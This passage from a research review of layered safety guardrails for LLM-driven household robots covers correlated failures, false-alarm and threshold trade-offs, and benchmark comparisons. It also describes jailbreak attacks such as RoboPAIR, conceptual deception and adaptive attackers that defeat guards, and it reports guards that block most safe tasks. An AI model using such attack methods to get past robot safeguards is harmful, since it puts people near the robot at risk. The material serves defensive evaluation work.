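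The paper supports this design with worked examples but no measurements of a complete system. It acknowledges that the design's main weakness is that the guard and the planner may fail on the same cases, even if they are built on large models from different companies, because those models may have learned from much of the same data. The paper calls for ways to measure this dependence between failures.

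*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is mainly about this worry. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and using all ten would be no safer than using one. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven general reasons why such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the reasons apply to several techniques, though with notable variation.

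Their analysis is theoretical and mainly covers training methods for highly capable systems, so little of it applies to plan checks or motion filters. One example that does apply is that representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable counterpart in the model's hidden states. A probe and a steering vector would then fail together, but a filter that measures distance with a laser would be unaffected.

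The two papers are compatible, because separate modules make it possible for layers to fail independently but don't guarantee it. Dung and Mai add that research should often favour a technique with weaknesses the other layers don't share over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as they do. For a robot, that is a reason to prefer a physical filter with its own distance sensor to another language model that reads the request.

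### Which hazards each layer can detect

The table compares the layers on particular hazards. It assumes that the probe and the steering method use only the text of the request, and that the plan check and the physical filter use the same scene description.

| Hazard | Probe or steering | Plan check | Physical filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set fire to the curtain" | Usually | If a rule covers it | Only with limits based on meaning |
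| "Put the fork in the microwave and turn it on" | Often | If a rule covers it | If it recognises the metal |
| "Turn on the microwave", with a fork already inside | No | If the fork is in the scene description | No |
| The stove stays on after cooking | No | If it keeps track of earlier steps | No |
| Two harmless steps are dangerous together | Only if the request reveals both | If it examines the whole plan | No |
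| A person walks into the arm's path | No | Only if it repeats the check in time | Yes |
| A person is missing from the scene description | No | No | No |
| The robot has recorded a cup of bleach as water | No | No | No |
| A new product is dangerous in a way that no rule or example covers | No | No | No |

In the middle rows, one layer catches what the others miss, so combining them is clearly worthwhile. In the last three rows, no layer can detect the problem, so stricter thresholds wouldn't help. The physical filter could detect the missing person if it had its own laser scanner. For the bleach, the robot would have to read the bottle or ask somebody, and the new product needs a new rule.

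An entry such as "if it examines the whole plan" is a real restriction because, according to *PlanGuard* (2026), existing detectors for robots judge each subtask separately and miss dangers that arise from the combination. The paper's own guard examines the whole plan together with the robot's surroundings. Its compact version, PlanGuard-2B, had an average accuracy of 87.15%.

Coverage also depends on the attack. RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate to 2.3% in its designers' simulations. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a later test on another benchmark, with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview as the planner. In that test, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81.11% to 31.11%, but conceptual deception still succeeded in 94.44% of attempts. A developer who used the 2.3% in a calculation for a different robot could underestimate the attack's success rate by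 a factor of more than ten, even if the layers' failures were uncorrelated.

### Adding up the false alarms

Every layer that can block a task also blocks some safe ones. Suppose an operator combines three checks with false-positive rates measured on SafeAgentBench's safe tasks: PRISM on the request (13.7%), Llama Guard on the plan (21.7%) and AgentSpec on each action (3.4%). If their false alarms are independent, the share of safe tasks blocked is

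1 − (1 − 0.137)(1 − 0.217)(1 − 0.034) ≈ 0.35

The robot would refuse about a third of its ordinary work. The figure would be 22% if the false alarms overlapped as much as possible and 39% if they never overlapped. Overlap helps here because the robot refuses fewer harmless requests, but when misses overlap, more dangers get past every layer. The same cause can produce both kinds of overlap. For example, layers that all react to the word "knife" will block the same harmless requests and miss the same dangers that involve no alarming word.

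AgentSpec let about 80% of attacks through in the guardrail benchmark, so its low rate is less of an advantage than it seems.

Blocking a task only when at least two of the three checks flag it would reduce false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, the share of safe tasks blocked would fall from 35% to 4%. But this rule loses the benefit of combining layers with different strengths. If only the plan check can detect the fork already in the microwave, the task will go ahead because the other two checks won't flag it. Requiring agreement is better suited to several checks of the same kind, such as three classifiers that all read the request. A physical filter should always be able to act alone.

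Safety margins on distance can also add up. Suppose the scene check, the plan check and the physical filter each add 0.5 metres because a person's position is uncertain. The robot then stays 1.5 metres further from the person than the rule requires, which may keep it out of every hallway in the house. The modular-guardrail paper calls for dividing caution among the layers instead of applying the strictest limit at each one.

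In its example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child comes in. The monitoring software passes the child's position to the action gate as a moving zone to avoid, rather than rejecting the plan and stopping the robot. The zone's radius is 1.0 metre because the pan is hot, compared with 0.3 metres when the only risk is a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance. This arrangement counts the uncertainty once, at the layer that can measure it best.

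### When almost every instruction is harmless

Benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of safe and hazardous tasks, but a household robot will receive far more safe ones. Suppose 10 in 10,000 instructions are harmful. A probe that detects 81% of harmful instructions and wrongly flags 13.7% of safe ones would raise about 8 true alarms and 1,370 false ones, so about one alarm in 170 would be real.

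At 30 instructions a day, the household would take about 11 months to give 10,000 instructions. It would get about four needless refusals a day, and the probe would miss two of the ten hazards. For half of the alarms to be real at this detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%, far below the lowest rate in the guardrail benchmark, 1.67%.

If somebody is attacking the robot and half of the instructions are harmful, about 86% of the same probe's alarms are real. A robot in a hotel lobby might therefore need a stricter threshold than one in a private home. A robot could also tighten its threshold for a while after several suspicious requests in a row.

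PRISM's results at three thresholds give an idea of the drawbacks of extra caution. The table is based on the assumption that the ten harmful instructions resemble the benchmark's situational hazards.

| Change | Extra hazards caught per 10,000 instructions | Extra safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks blocked per extra hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no probe to a threshold of 0.5 | 8.1 | 1,369 | 170 |
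| From 0.5 to 0.35 | 0.4 | 200 | 540 |
| From 0.35 to 0.03 | 0.6 | 1,159 | 1,800 |

The last column shows how many times worse a missed hazard must be than a needless refusal to justify each step. Lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.03 makes sense only if it is more than 1,800 times as bad. A house fire plainly is, but a scratched table isn't, so one threshold for all hazards is a poor choice. An operator could set a low threshold for requests involving heat, blades or chemicals and a higher one for the rest.

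Somebody whose robot refuses four harmless requests a day may look for a way to turn the checks off, and one setting might disable all of them. Dung and Mai list the burden of safety measures among the failure modes that different techniques may share, because people who find the burden too great will do without the protection.

### Using a cheap check to trigger a costly one

An operator can use a probe to select requests for a slower, more accurate check rather than to block them directly. The operator sets the probe's threshold low, so that it flags most hazards along with many safe tasks, and the slower check determines which flagged requests to block.

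Suppose the resource-intensive check catches 90% of the hazards it receives and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe tasks. The table compares three arrangements for 10,000 instructions, 10 of them harmful.

| Arrangement | Hazards blocked | Safe tasks blocked | Runs of the costly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM blocks at a threshold of 0.5 | 8.1 | 1,369 | 0 |
| The costly check examines everything | 9.0 | 500 | 10,000 |
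| PRISM flags at 0.03 and the costly check decides | 8.2 | 136 | 2,736 |

The staged arrangement blocks about as many hazards as the probe alone, with a tenth of the needless refusals. If the slow check takes 7.6 seconds per task, as RoboGuard does, staging cuts the average wait to about 2.1 seconds, and nearly three quarters of tasks are hardly delayed.

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the second check's usual error rate. The safe tasks that the probe flags are the ones that look dangerous, so the second check is likely to make more mistakes on them than on ordinary tasks. If it blocked 20% of them instead of 5%, needless refusals would rise from 136 to 545, more than if it had checked every task and blocked 5% of the safe ones.

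The savings also depend on the two checks making different mistakes. PlanGuard's compact model learned partly by imitating a larger one. A robot could use the compact model to flag plans and the larger one to decide on them, but the two would probably share some mistakes.

A more serious problem is that if only the probe can trigger the plan check, the plan check will never run on hazards that the probe misses, such as a fork already inside the microwave. Other events should trigger it too, such as any plan that turns on a heat source, picks up a blade or approaches a person. Fixed rules and the physical filter need so little computation that they can run all the time.

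### Time budgets and who can install each layer

A check that takes ten seconds is acceptable before a robot starts work but useless while its arm is swinging towards somebody. The measured guard times in the table come from the guardrail benchmark and are averages for a whole safe task. The limits are a reasonable starting point for a household robot.

| Layer | Measured time | Limit | Who can install it |
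|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Almost none | No noticeable delay | Whoever runs the planner's model |
| Probe on the planner's hidden states | About 2 ms | 0.2 s per request | Whoever runs the planner's model |
| Probe on a separate open model | 57–146 ms | 0.2 s per request | Anyone who controls the robot's incoming requests |
| Small guard model | 0.12–0.60 s | 1 s per request or plan | Anyone who can intercept the request or plan |
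| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | Less than 0.01 s | 10 ms per action | The developer of the robot's control software |
| Plan check with a large model (RoboGuard) | 7.6 s | 10 s, before the robot moves | The developer of the robot's control software |
| Large-model check before every action (RoboSafe) | 22.8 s | 1 s per action, or pause first | The developer of the robot's control software |
| Physical filter | 22 ms per cycle at 45 cycles a second | 20 ms per cycle | The manufacturer, or a specialist with access to the motor commands |

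The time limits are strict for a moving robot because people move too. During a 0.6-second delay, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second get 1.14 metres closer. A slow check therefore has to finish before the robot moves, or run in the background while the physical filter keeps a larger distance. The modular-guardrail paper recommends the second option, in which the action gate makes cautious adjustments until the decision gate finishes.

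If a check exceeds its time limit, the software should treat the result as "not approved" and the robot should stay in, or move to, a state where it can wait. Treating a timeout as approval would let an attacker defeat the check by slowing it down.

Early checks also end bad tasks sooner. When Llama Guard blocked an attack by checking the request, the run took 2% to 6% as long as one without a guard. When it checked the plan, the run took 30% to 88% as long, because the planner had to finish the plan first. RoboGuard's blocked runs took up to 3.8 times as long as runs without a guard, because every rejected plan led to another attempt.

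An operator's access to the robot's software determines which layers they can use. A hotel that rents its planner over the internet can still run a separate probe and a plan check. The operator of a VLA has no plan to check, so they depend more heavily on the physical filter. A household can usually change little beyond the settings, so most of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer.

Ordinary computer security doesn't replace the manufacturer's part. *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that a program can stay within its software permissions and still command an unsafe movement.

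### Measuring the combination

Testing two layers separately does not show how they will behave together. Wang and colleagues' guardrail benchmark tests each guard alone, so it does not measure how often two guards both miss the same case. The published figures for steering, plan checks and physical filters also come from different robots and tasks.

The chatbot defence JBShield provides some evidence on combining jailbreak defences. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against its two steps together, and 12% or 13% of the time when one step was removed. If the undefended rate was 61%, as in the main results, two independent steps would have reduced it to about 2.6%. The steps therefore seem to complement each other well, even though they act on the same model. But both steps steer the model and were tested on chat prompts, so the result doesn't predict how well steering would combine with a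 motion filter.

A developer can measure how often the layers miss the same hazards by running them all on one set of hazards and recording which layers catch each one. In a simulator, the software has to let blocked tasks continue so that the later layers still receive a plan or a movement to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and check software, proposes a coincident-failure ratio for this purpose, measured on situations with known flaws. A simple version for two layers divides the number of hazards that both miss by the number expected if their failures were independent.

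Suppose two layers each miss 60 of 300 hazards. If their misses were independent, we would expect 12 hazards to get past both. If 39 do, the ratio of actual to expected shared misses is 3.25, and the second layer gives much less protection than its own miss rate suggests. The same ratio for Ron and colleagues' programs is 3.7.

The developer should calculate the ratio for each class of hazard as well as for the whole set, because a good average can hide a class that every layer misses. Switching off one layer at a time and repeating the test also helps. If removing the guard model leaves the hazard success rate unchanged but cuts the false-positive rate from 35% to 17%, the robot works better without it.

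## Testing the whole defence

Most published tests measure one layer on one team's robot, so a developer who combines several layers has to test the combination. Every run should use the same robot, planner version, scenes, tasks and starting positions. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might only mean the tasks were easier.

### A test procedure

Suppose a defence has five layers: a probe, steering, a scene check, a plan check and a physical filter. The developer runs the same tasks in 12 configurations.

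| Configuration | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | How much harm and useful work the robot does without protection |
| One layer alone | 5 | What each layer can do by itself |
| All layers | 1 | What the operator would actually use |
| All layers except one | 5 | What each layer adds to the others |

Testing 300 harmful tasks under each of five types of attack, plus 300 safe tasks, takes 1,800 runs per configuration, or 21,600 runs for all 12 configurations. At one minute per run, this takes 15 days on one simulator. A real robot can repeat only a small part of the test, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects.

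The tests should include harmful tasks that cover explicit, situational and temporal hazards, and safe tasks that look dangerous, such as bringing a knife to the chopping board. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, add physically safe actions that nobody authorised, such as following a sign and taking a package to the wrong room. They score safety, authorisation and useful completion separately, so a robot can't get a good result just by standing still.

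It also helps to record the stage at which each attack failed. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a robot recognised the relevant objects, whether it refused or wrote a plan, and whether the plan worked in the simulator. If an attack meant to make a robot burn a curtain fails because the robot never recognised the lighter, that failure isn't evidence that the plan check works.

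People testing a real robot can influence the result without meaning to. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, describes a stricter protocol with 50 hardware runs or 200 simulated runs per task and condition. The runs are done in random order, and the testers don't know which controller they are testing.

### Removing one layer at a time

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which concerns software agents, proposes a table with one row per layer and one column per measure. Each entry is the change in that measure when that layer is switched off. The paper leaves the full experiment to future work, but a similar test of VIRF, a robot plan checker, shows why more than one measure is needed.

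In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), VIRF normally sends the planner an explanation when it rejects a plan. Without these explanations, the hazardous action rate was still 0%, but the rate of wrong rejections reached 33.0%, the highest of any version. A test that counted only hazardous actions would have missed this effect. The hazardous action rate also depended on the source of the rules. It was 11.0% with only the rules that software had extracted from documents and 1.0% with only the handwritten ones.

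Removing one layer at a time can also give misleading results when two layers overlap. Suppose the probe and the plan check stop the same 80 of 100 attacks. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both lets 80 more attacks through. The runs with one layer alone reveal the problem, because they show that each layer stops those 80 attacks by itself. Before dropping a layer, the developer should also test removing each pair, which adds ten configurations for five layers.

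### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks measures protection against people who have never studied the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for chatbots and software agents, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and put more effort into them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences, and they succeeded in every scenario.

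None of these defences protected a robot, and a filter that measures distance with a laser doesn't depend on wording. But the result applies directly to probes, guard models and any other layer that reads the request. Combining such layers may not be enough either. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered chatbot safeguard that stopped every attack in one test set. Yet a later attack that targeted the layers one by one succeeded 33% of the time without any access to the safeguard.

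A robot test should therefore repeat the attacks at several levels of access.

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Attacks prepared in advance, with no access to the defended robot |
| Output only | Can give instructions and watch what the robot does |
| Scores | Also receives numerical results, such as the probe's danger score |
| Scene | Can place objects, signs or labels where the robot will see them |
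| Full knowledge | Has the rules, thresholds, model weights and hidden states |

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against attackers with four levels of access, none of which let the attacker change the scene. The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as the level of access, so the developer should fix it in advance and publish it. *Physical AI* adds that each test of a defence against adaptive attackers needs a matching test on harmless tasks.

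### Six guardrails on the same robot

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published the first comparison of guards from different teams on one simulated household robot. The planner, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a complete list of actions. The researchers applied five types of attack to SafeAgentBench's 300 hazardous tasks and used its 300 safe tasks to measure false positives, completion and delay.

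Earlier sections introduced five of the guards: the classifiers Llama Guard and EMBGuard, the plan check RoboGuard, and AgentSpec and RoboSafe, which check each action. The sixth, MADRA, has several language-model agents debate whether a request is safe. The researchers tested each classifier on the request and on the plan, with and without the robot's camera image. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

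| Guard | Bypass rate, GPT-4o | Hazard success rate, GPT-4o | Bypass rate, DeepSeek | Hazard success rate, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | – | 41.91% |
| Llama Guard, request | 40.00% | 20.10% | 40.31% | 17.69% |
| Llama Guard, request and image | 54.46% | 28.55% | 55.42% | 24.59% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | 48.33% | 20.17% |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 66.11% | 34.11% | 68.94% | 29.45% |
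| EMBGuard, request | 33.07% | 19.72% | 32.06% | 17.47% |
| EMBGuard, request and image | 64.07% | 32.37% | 65.06% | 29.55% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | 40.29% | 18.21% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 66.23% | 31.15% | 69.37% | 27.27% |
| RoboGuard | 82.05% | 23.85% | 92.67% | 23.70% |
| AgentSpec | 80.47% | 35.55% | 79.86% | 31.56% |
| RoboSafe | 7.24% | 5.75% | 22.54% | 15.07% |
| MADRA | 22.08% | 13.41% | 47.91% | 24.60% |

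Every guard reduced harm. RoboSafe reduced it most, but largely by stopping the robot from working. The next table covers the safe tasks. A dash means the paper shows the value only in a chart.

| Guard | False positives, GPT-4o | False positives, DeepSeek | Safe tasks completed, GPT-4o | Latency ratio, GPT-4o | Latency ratio, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 64.77% | 1 | 1 |
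| Llama Guard, request | 2.68% | 2.68% | – | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
| Llama Guard, request and image | 1.67% | 1.67% | – | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
| Llama Guard, plan | 21.67% | 18.39% | 53.00% | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91 |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 11.71% | – | 57.86% | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
| EMBGuard, request | – | 18.06% | – | 0.96 | 0.91–2.22 |
| EMBGuard, plan | 31.10% | 26.76% | 45.82% | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
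| EMBGuard, plan and image | 19.40% | 18.12% | 50.50% | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
| RoboGuard | – | 3.34% | – | 2.77 | 15.05 |
| AgentSpec | 3.36% | 3.68% | 63.76% | 1.03 | Slightly above 1 |
| RoboSafe | 91.00% | 74.92% | 11.33% | 4.45 | 20.40 |
| MADRA | – | 5.67% | – | 2.67 | 4.70 |

Llama Guard raised far more false alarms when it checked the plan than when it checked the request. The researchers suggest that the verbs in a list of low-level actions look riskier out of context. They also rank the guards by averaging the five measures, which puts Llama Guard on the request first and RoboSafe last with both planners. But this ranking gives speed the same weight as preventing harm, and about 20% of attacks still ended in harm with the top-ranked guard. An operator should choose weights that suit the robot.

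RoboGuard's bypass rate seems inconsistent with its hazard success rate. If RoboGuard never intervened in 82.05% of attacks, it intervened in only 17.95%. Preventing harm in all of those would have lowered the hazard success rate from 47.74% to about 30%, yet it fell to 23.85%. The benchmark may have counted a run as a bypass when RoboGuard rejected the first plan and accepted a later, safer one. The hazard success rate is therefore the more reliable measure of how well RoboGuard protects against attacks.

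MADRA's results are harder to explain. Its bypass rate more than doubled when the planner changed from GPT-4o to DeepSeek, even though MADRA checks the request before the planner starts. The researchers attribute this to attacks that adapt to each planner, which could explain the increase under RoboPAIR from 22.67% to 73.88%. But the rate also rose from 29.67% to 61.33% under a fixed template, which should be the same for both planners. Llama Guard's rate under that template barely changed, from 37.84% to 38.33%. Something else must have affected MADRA, perhaps a change in the model that ran it.

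All these figures probably overstate how well the guards work, because the automated attacks adapted to the planner or a substitute model, never to the guard. The comparison also ran entirely in simulation and did not test steering or any combination of guards. The two planners are older than the best models of late 2026, so the harm rate without defences could be different today.

### Why camera images weakened two classifiers

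Adding the camera image raised the bypass rate of both classifiers, at both stages and with both planners, even though a picture of the room should help a guard detect a hazard such as a fork in the microwave. EMBGuard's bypass rate on requests nearly doubled, from 33.07% to 64.07%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the image mostly shows an ordinary home, which weakens the warning in the text and pushes the classifier towards "safe". False positives fell whenever the researchers added the image, which fits this explanation.

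With the image, the classifiers became more lenient and apparently also worse at telling harmful tasks from safe ones. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard caught 55.6% of attacks and blocked 21.7% of safe tasks from the plan alone, a gap of 34 percentage points. When the image was added, it caught 33.9% and blocked 11.7%, a gap of 22 points. EMBGuard's gap on plans fell from 31 points to 14. A stricter threshold might therefore not restore the lost protection.

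The finding applies to two classifiers that received the text and one image together, so it does not justify ignoring the scene. A developer could instead convert the image into a list of objects and check the plan against that list, or run separate checks on the text and the image and compare their results. Either design would need the same test with and without the image.

### RoboJailBench

In *RoboJailBench* (May 2026), Yeke, Cai and colleagues tested two defences on a wider range of scenes. They took 100 images from each of five existing collections: DROID and RH20T (robot arms handling objects), RoboVQA and Robo2VLM (questions about robot tasks), and an NVIDIA collection of driving scenes. They created a sixth collection, RJB-Instructions, with 90 generated images covering 18 types of harm, from collisions to secret filming.

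Each image comes with one harmful and one harmless goal for the robot to carry out in that scene. In one scene, the harmful goal is to smash a water bottle on the counter and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. This pairing prevents a defence from doing well by reacting to the scene alone. But nearly all the harmful goals are explicit hazards, because the researchers wanted the goals to be clearly malicious.

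The security rate *S* is the share of attacks that the robot rejects, averaged over four types of attack. The utility rate *U* is the share of harmless goals that it accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*SU* / (*S* + *U*)

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance. A robot that rejects everything has *S* = 100% and *U* = 0%, so it scores 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

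The target was Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. The two defences were RoboGuard and a safety prompt from Google that reminds the model that its answers have real consequences.

| Collection | No defence | Safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 89.03 | 94.60 | 91.45 |
| RoboVQA | 57.07 | 64.65 | 65.55 |
| RH20T | 56.39 | 67.52 | 62.78 |
| Robo2VLM | 84.81 | 97.44 | 91.01 |
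| NVIDIA driving scenes | 72.48 | 70.55 | 77.68 |
| RJB-Instructions | 67.20 | 69.55 | 78.79 |

The paragraph of text and RoboGuard, which checks plans with formal logic, each had the best score on three of the six collections, and the overall difference between them was within the margin of error. RoboGuard did better against RoboPAIR on most collections, but it stopped none of the otherwise successful conceptual-deception attacks on any of them.

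The score obscures this weakness because it averages over attacks, while a real attacker can choose the one that works. On RJB-Instructions, RoboGuard's average security rate was 65%, but its rate against conceptual deception was 5.56%. Using 5.56% as *S* would lower its score from 78.79 to about 10.5.

Without any attack or defence, five recent models rejected between 88% and 98% of the harmful goals, far more than the GPT-4 robots in SafeAgentBench did. Newer models may be more careful, but this test was also easier. The models were instructed to answer "deny" to malicious requests and "okay" to harmless ones, and the undefended models never had to produce a plan. No robot moved, even in simulation, so the benchmark measures whether models accept harmful goals, not whether robots cause physical harm.

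### Why independent results were worse

In the two independent tests, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate much less than in its designers' own test.

| | Designers' test | Guardrail comparison | RJB-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR success without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 49.66% | 81.11% |
| RoboPAIR success with RoboGuard | 2.3% | 29.35% | 31.11% |
| Relative reduction | 98% | 41% | 62% |
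| Robot's task | Move around and inspect | Handle household objects | Various, judged from one image |
| What counts as success | Harmful behaviour by the planner | Harm in the simulator | Acceptance of the harmful goal |
| Source of the scene description | Semantic map | Simulator | Model's description of one image |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. In the designers' test, many harmful plans involved going to a person or a dangerous place, which a formula such as `G ¬goto(person_1)` can forbid. A household robot can put, pour, break and switch on many objects, and the danger often depends on the combination of actions and objects. Half of SafeAgentBench's hazard types concern damage to property, which the designers' three rules did not cover, so a robot could soak a laptop without violating any of them.

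Yeke and colleagues also had to adapt RoboGuard. They added functions for picking up and placing objects, used a vision-language model to write the map, and patched the software so that badly formed formulas didn't crash it, but they kept the default rules. When the planner turned an instruction into function calls, it sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently", so the plan RoboGuard received no longer showed the danger. This limitation applies to any robot whose functions can't express force or temperature.

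The scoring rule favoured RoboGuard because an attack on the defended robot counted only if it had also succeeded without a defence. RoboGuard accepted 100% of harmless goals in every collection, more than the undefended model did. A guard that can only block shouldn't increase acceptance, so the test evidently did not count the model's own refusals the same way with and without the guard.

*RoboSafe*'s protection held up in the independent guardrail comparison with GPT-4o, but the robot completed only 17% as many safe tasks with the guard as without it. In the designers' own tests, the figure was 92%.

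Several differences between the tests could have contributed. In *RoboSafe*, the planners chose actions one at a time and could respond to what happened, and the guard used camera images. The comparison used a planner that wrote its whole list of actions at once and a text-only version of the guard, which may have had less evidence that an action was safe. The eight SafeAgentBench examples in the guard's starting memory may also have helped it in the designers' test.

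RoboSafe checks every action, so the chance of wrongly stopping a task grows with each step. If a task has five steps and the errors are independent, wrongly blocking 1.5% of actions stops about 7% of tasks, while wrongly blocking 38% stops about 91%. Finding the cause of the difference would require changing the planner, the images and the examples one at a time.

The reported speeds probably differ because the two teams measured different things. The designers reported 0.15 seconds with RoboSafe and 0.13 without it, while the comparison measured 22.8 seconds of checking per task. An extra 0.02 seconds is too short for a call to a large vision-language model, so the designers' figure almost certainly excludes that call.

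Familiar test material can also inflate a guard's score. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models for chatbots. The most accurate overall scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. An operator should treat the designers' result as what a guard can do under favourable conditions and repeat the test on their own robot with unpublished tasks.

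### How little a clean record proves

RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests on a real robot. Suppose its true failure rate were *p* and the trials were independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying learned controllers, uses the same formula with a different confidence level. For *n* = 35, the limit is 8.2%. A guard that fails once in every 12 or 13 attempts would still pass this test about 5% of the time.

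The formula also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Robot time with no failure, at 5 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in less than 5% of attempts | 59 | 93 | 5 hours |
| Fails in less than 1% | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| Fails in less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 250 hours |

Showing that the harm rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. A household robot that gets 30 ordinary instructions a day and causes harm in 0.1% of them will cause harm about once every 33 days.

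The trials also have to be independent. If all five rewordings of each harmful behaviour in RoboGuard's test succeed or fail together, the test effectively has only seven trials, and the upper limit is 35%. Similarly, testing one knife 300 times gives little evidence about scissors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about new objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of runs.

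The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on which attempts the developer counts. Chepuri and Srivastava made 240 attacks to test AuthGuard-R, which checks each action against a mission signed by the user. The planners followed 109 of the attacks, and AuthGuard-R blocked all 109 unauthorised actions. For the whole system, no failures in 240 attacks gives an upper limit of 1.2%. For AuthGuard-R alone, only the 109 unauthorised actions count, so the limit is 2.7%. An operator whose planner follows such attacks more often should use the second figure.

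Comparisons between two systems need similar care, because a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one controller succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83.3%) and another in 11 of 17 (64.7%). Two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

If the developer fixes a failure found in testing, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the claim, because they tested a different system. The developer also needs new tasks, since the repaired defence may work only on the ones that exposed the fault. The same applies after a change of planner, camera or gripper. *Physical AI* lists as an open problem how to work out which guarantees need retesting after such an update.

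### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that future attempts will resemble the test attempts. This may be reasonable for a family's ordinary requests, but an attacker looks for cases where the defence fails.

Suppose one harmful wording in 1,000 gets past the defence. A test with 299 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of finding no failure, and the developer could then claim a failure rate below 1%. That claim would be true for random wordings, but an attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and one who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. If the defence always gives the same answer to the same wording, the successful wording will work every time, and the attacker can share it with others.

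An attacker who gets feedback after each attempt will usually need fewer tries than this. Running more random trials doesn't solve the problem, because even at a rate of 0.01%, one wording in 10,000 works, and software can search for it automatically.

For deliberate attacks, the developer should therefore report the attackers' effort as well as their success rate. A useful report would include their level of access, the number of attempts per task, the time they had and the number of tasks on which at least one attempt caused harm. For instance, the 5.2% success rate against RoboGuard under full access applies only to attacks limited to 15 language-model calls.

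The operator can also make it harder to search for a successful attack by limiting repeated attempts, hiding the reasons for a refusal and alerting a person after several blocked requests. The test should include these measures, because an attacker who is locked out after 15 attempts is less likely to succeed than one who can keep trying all night.
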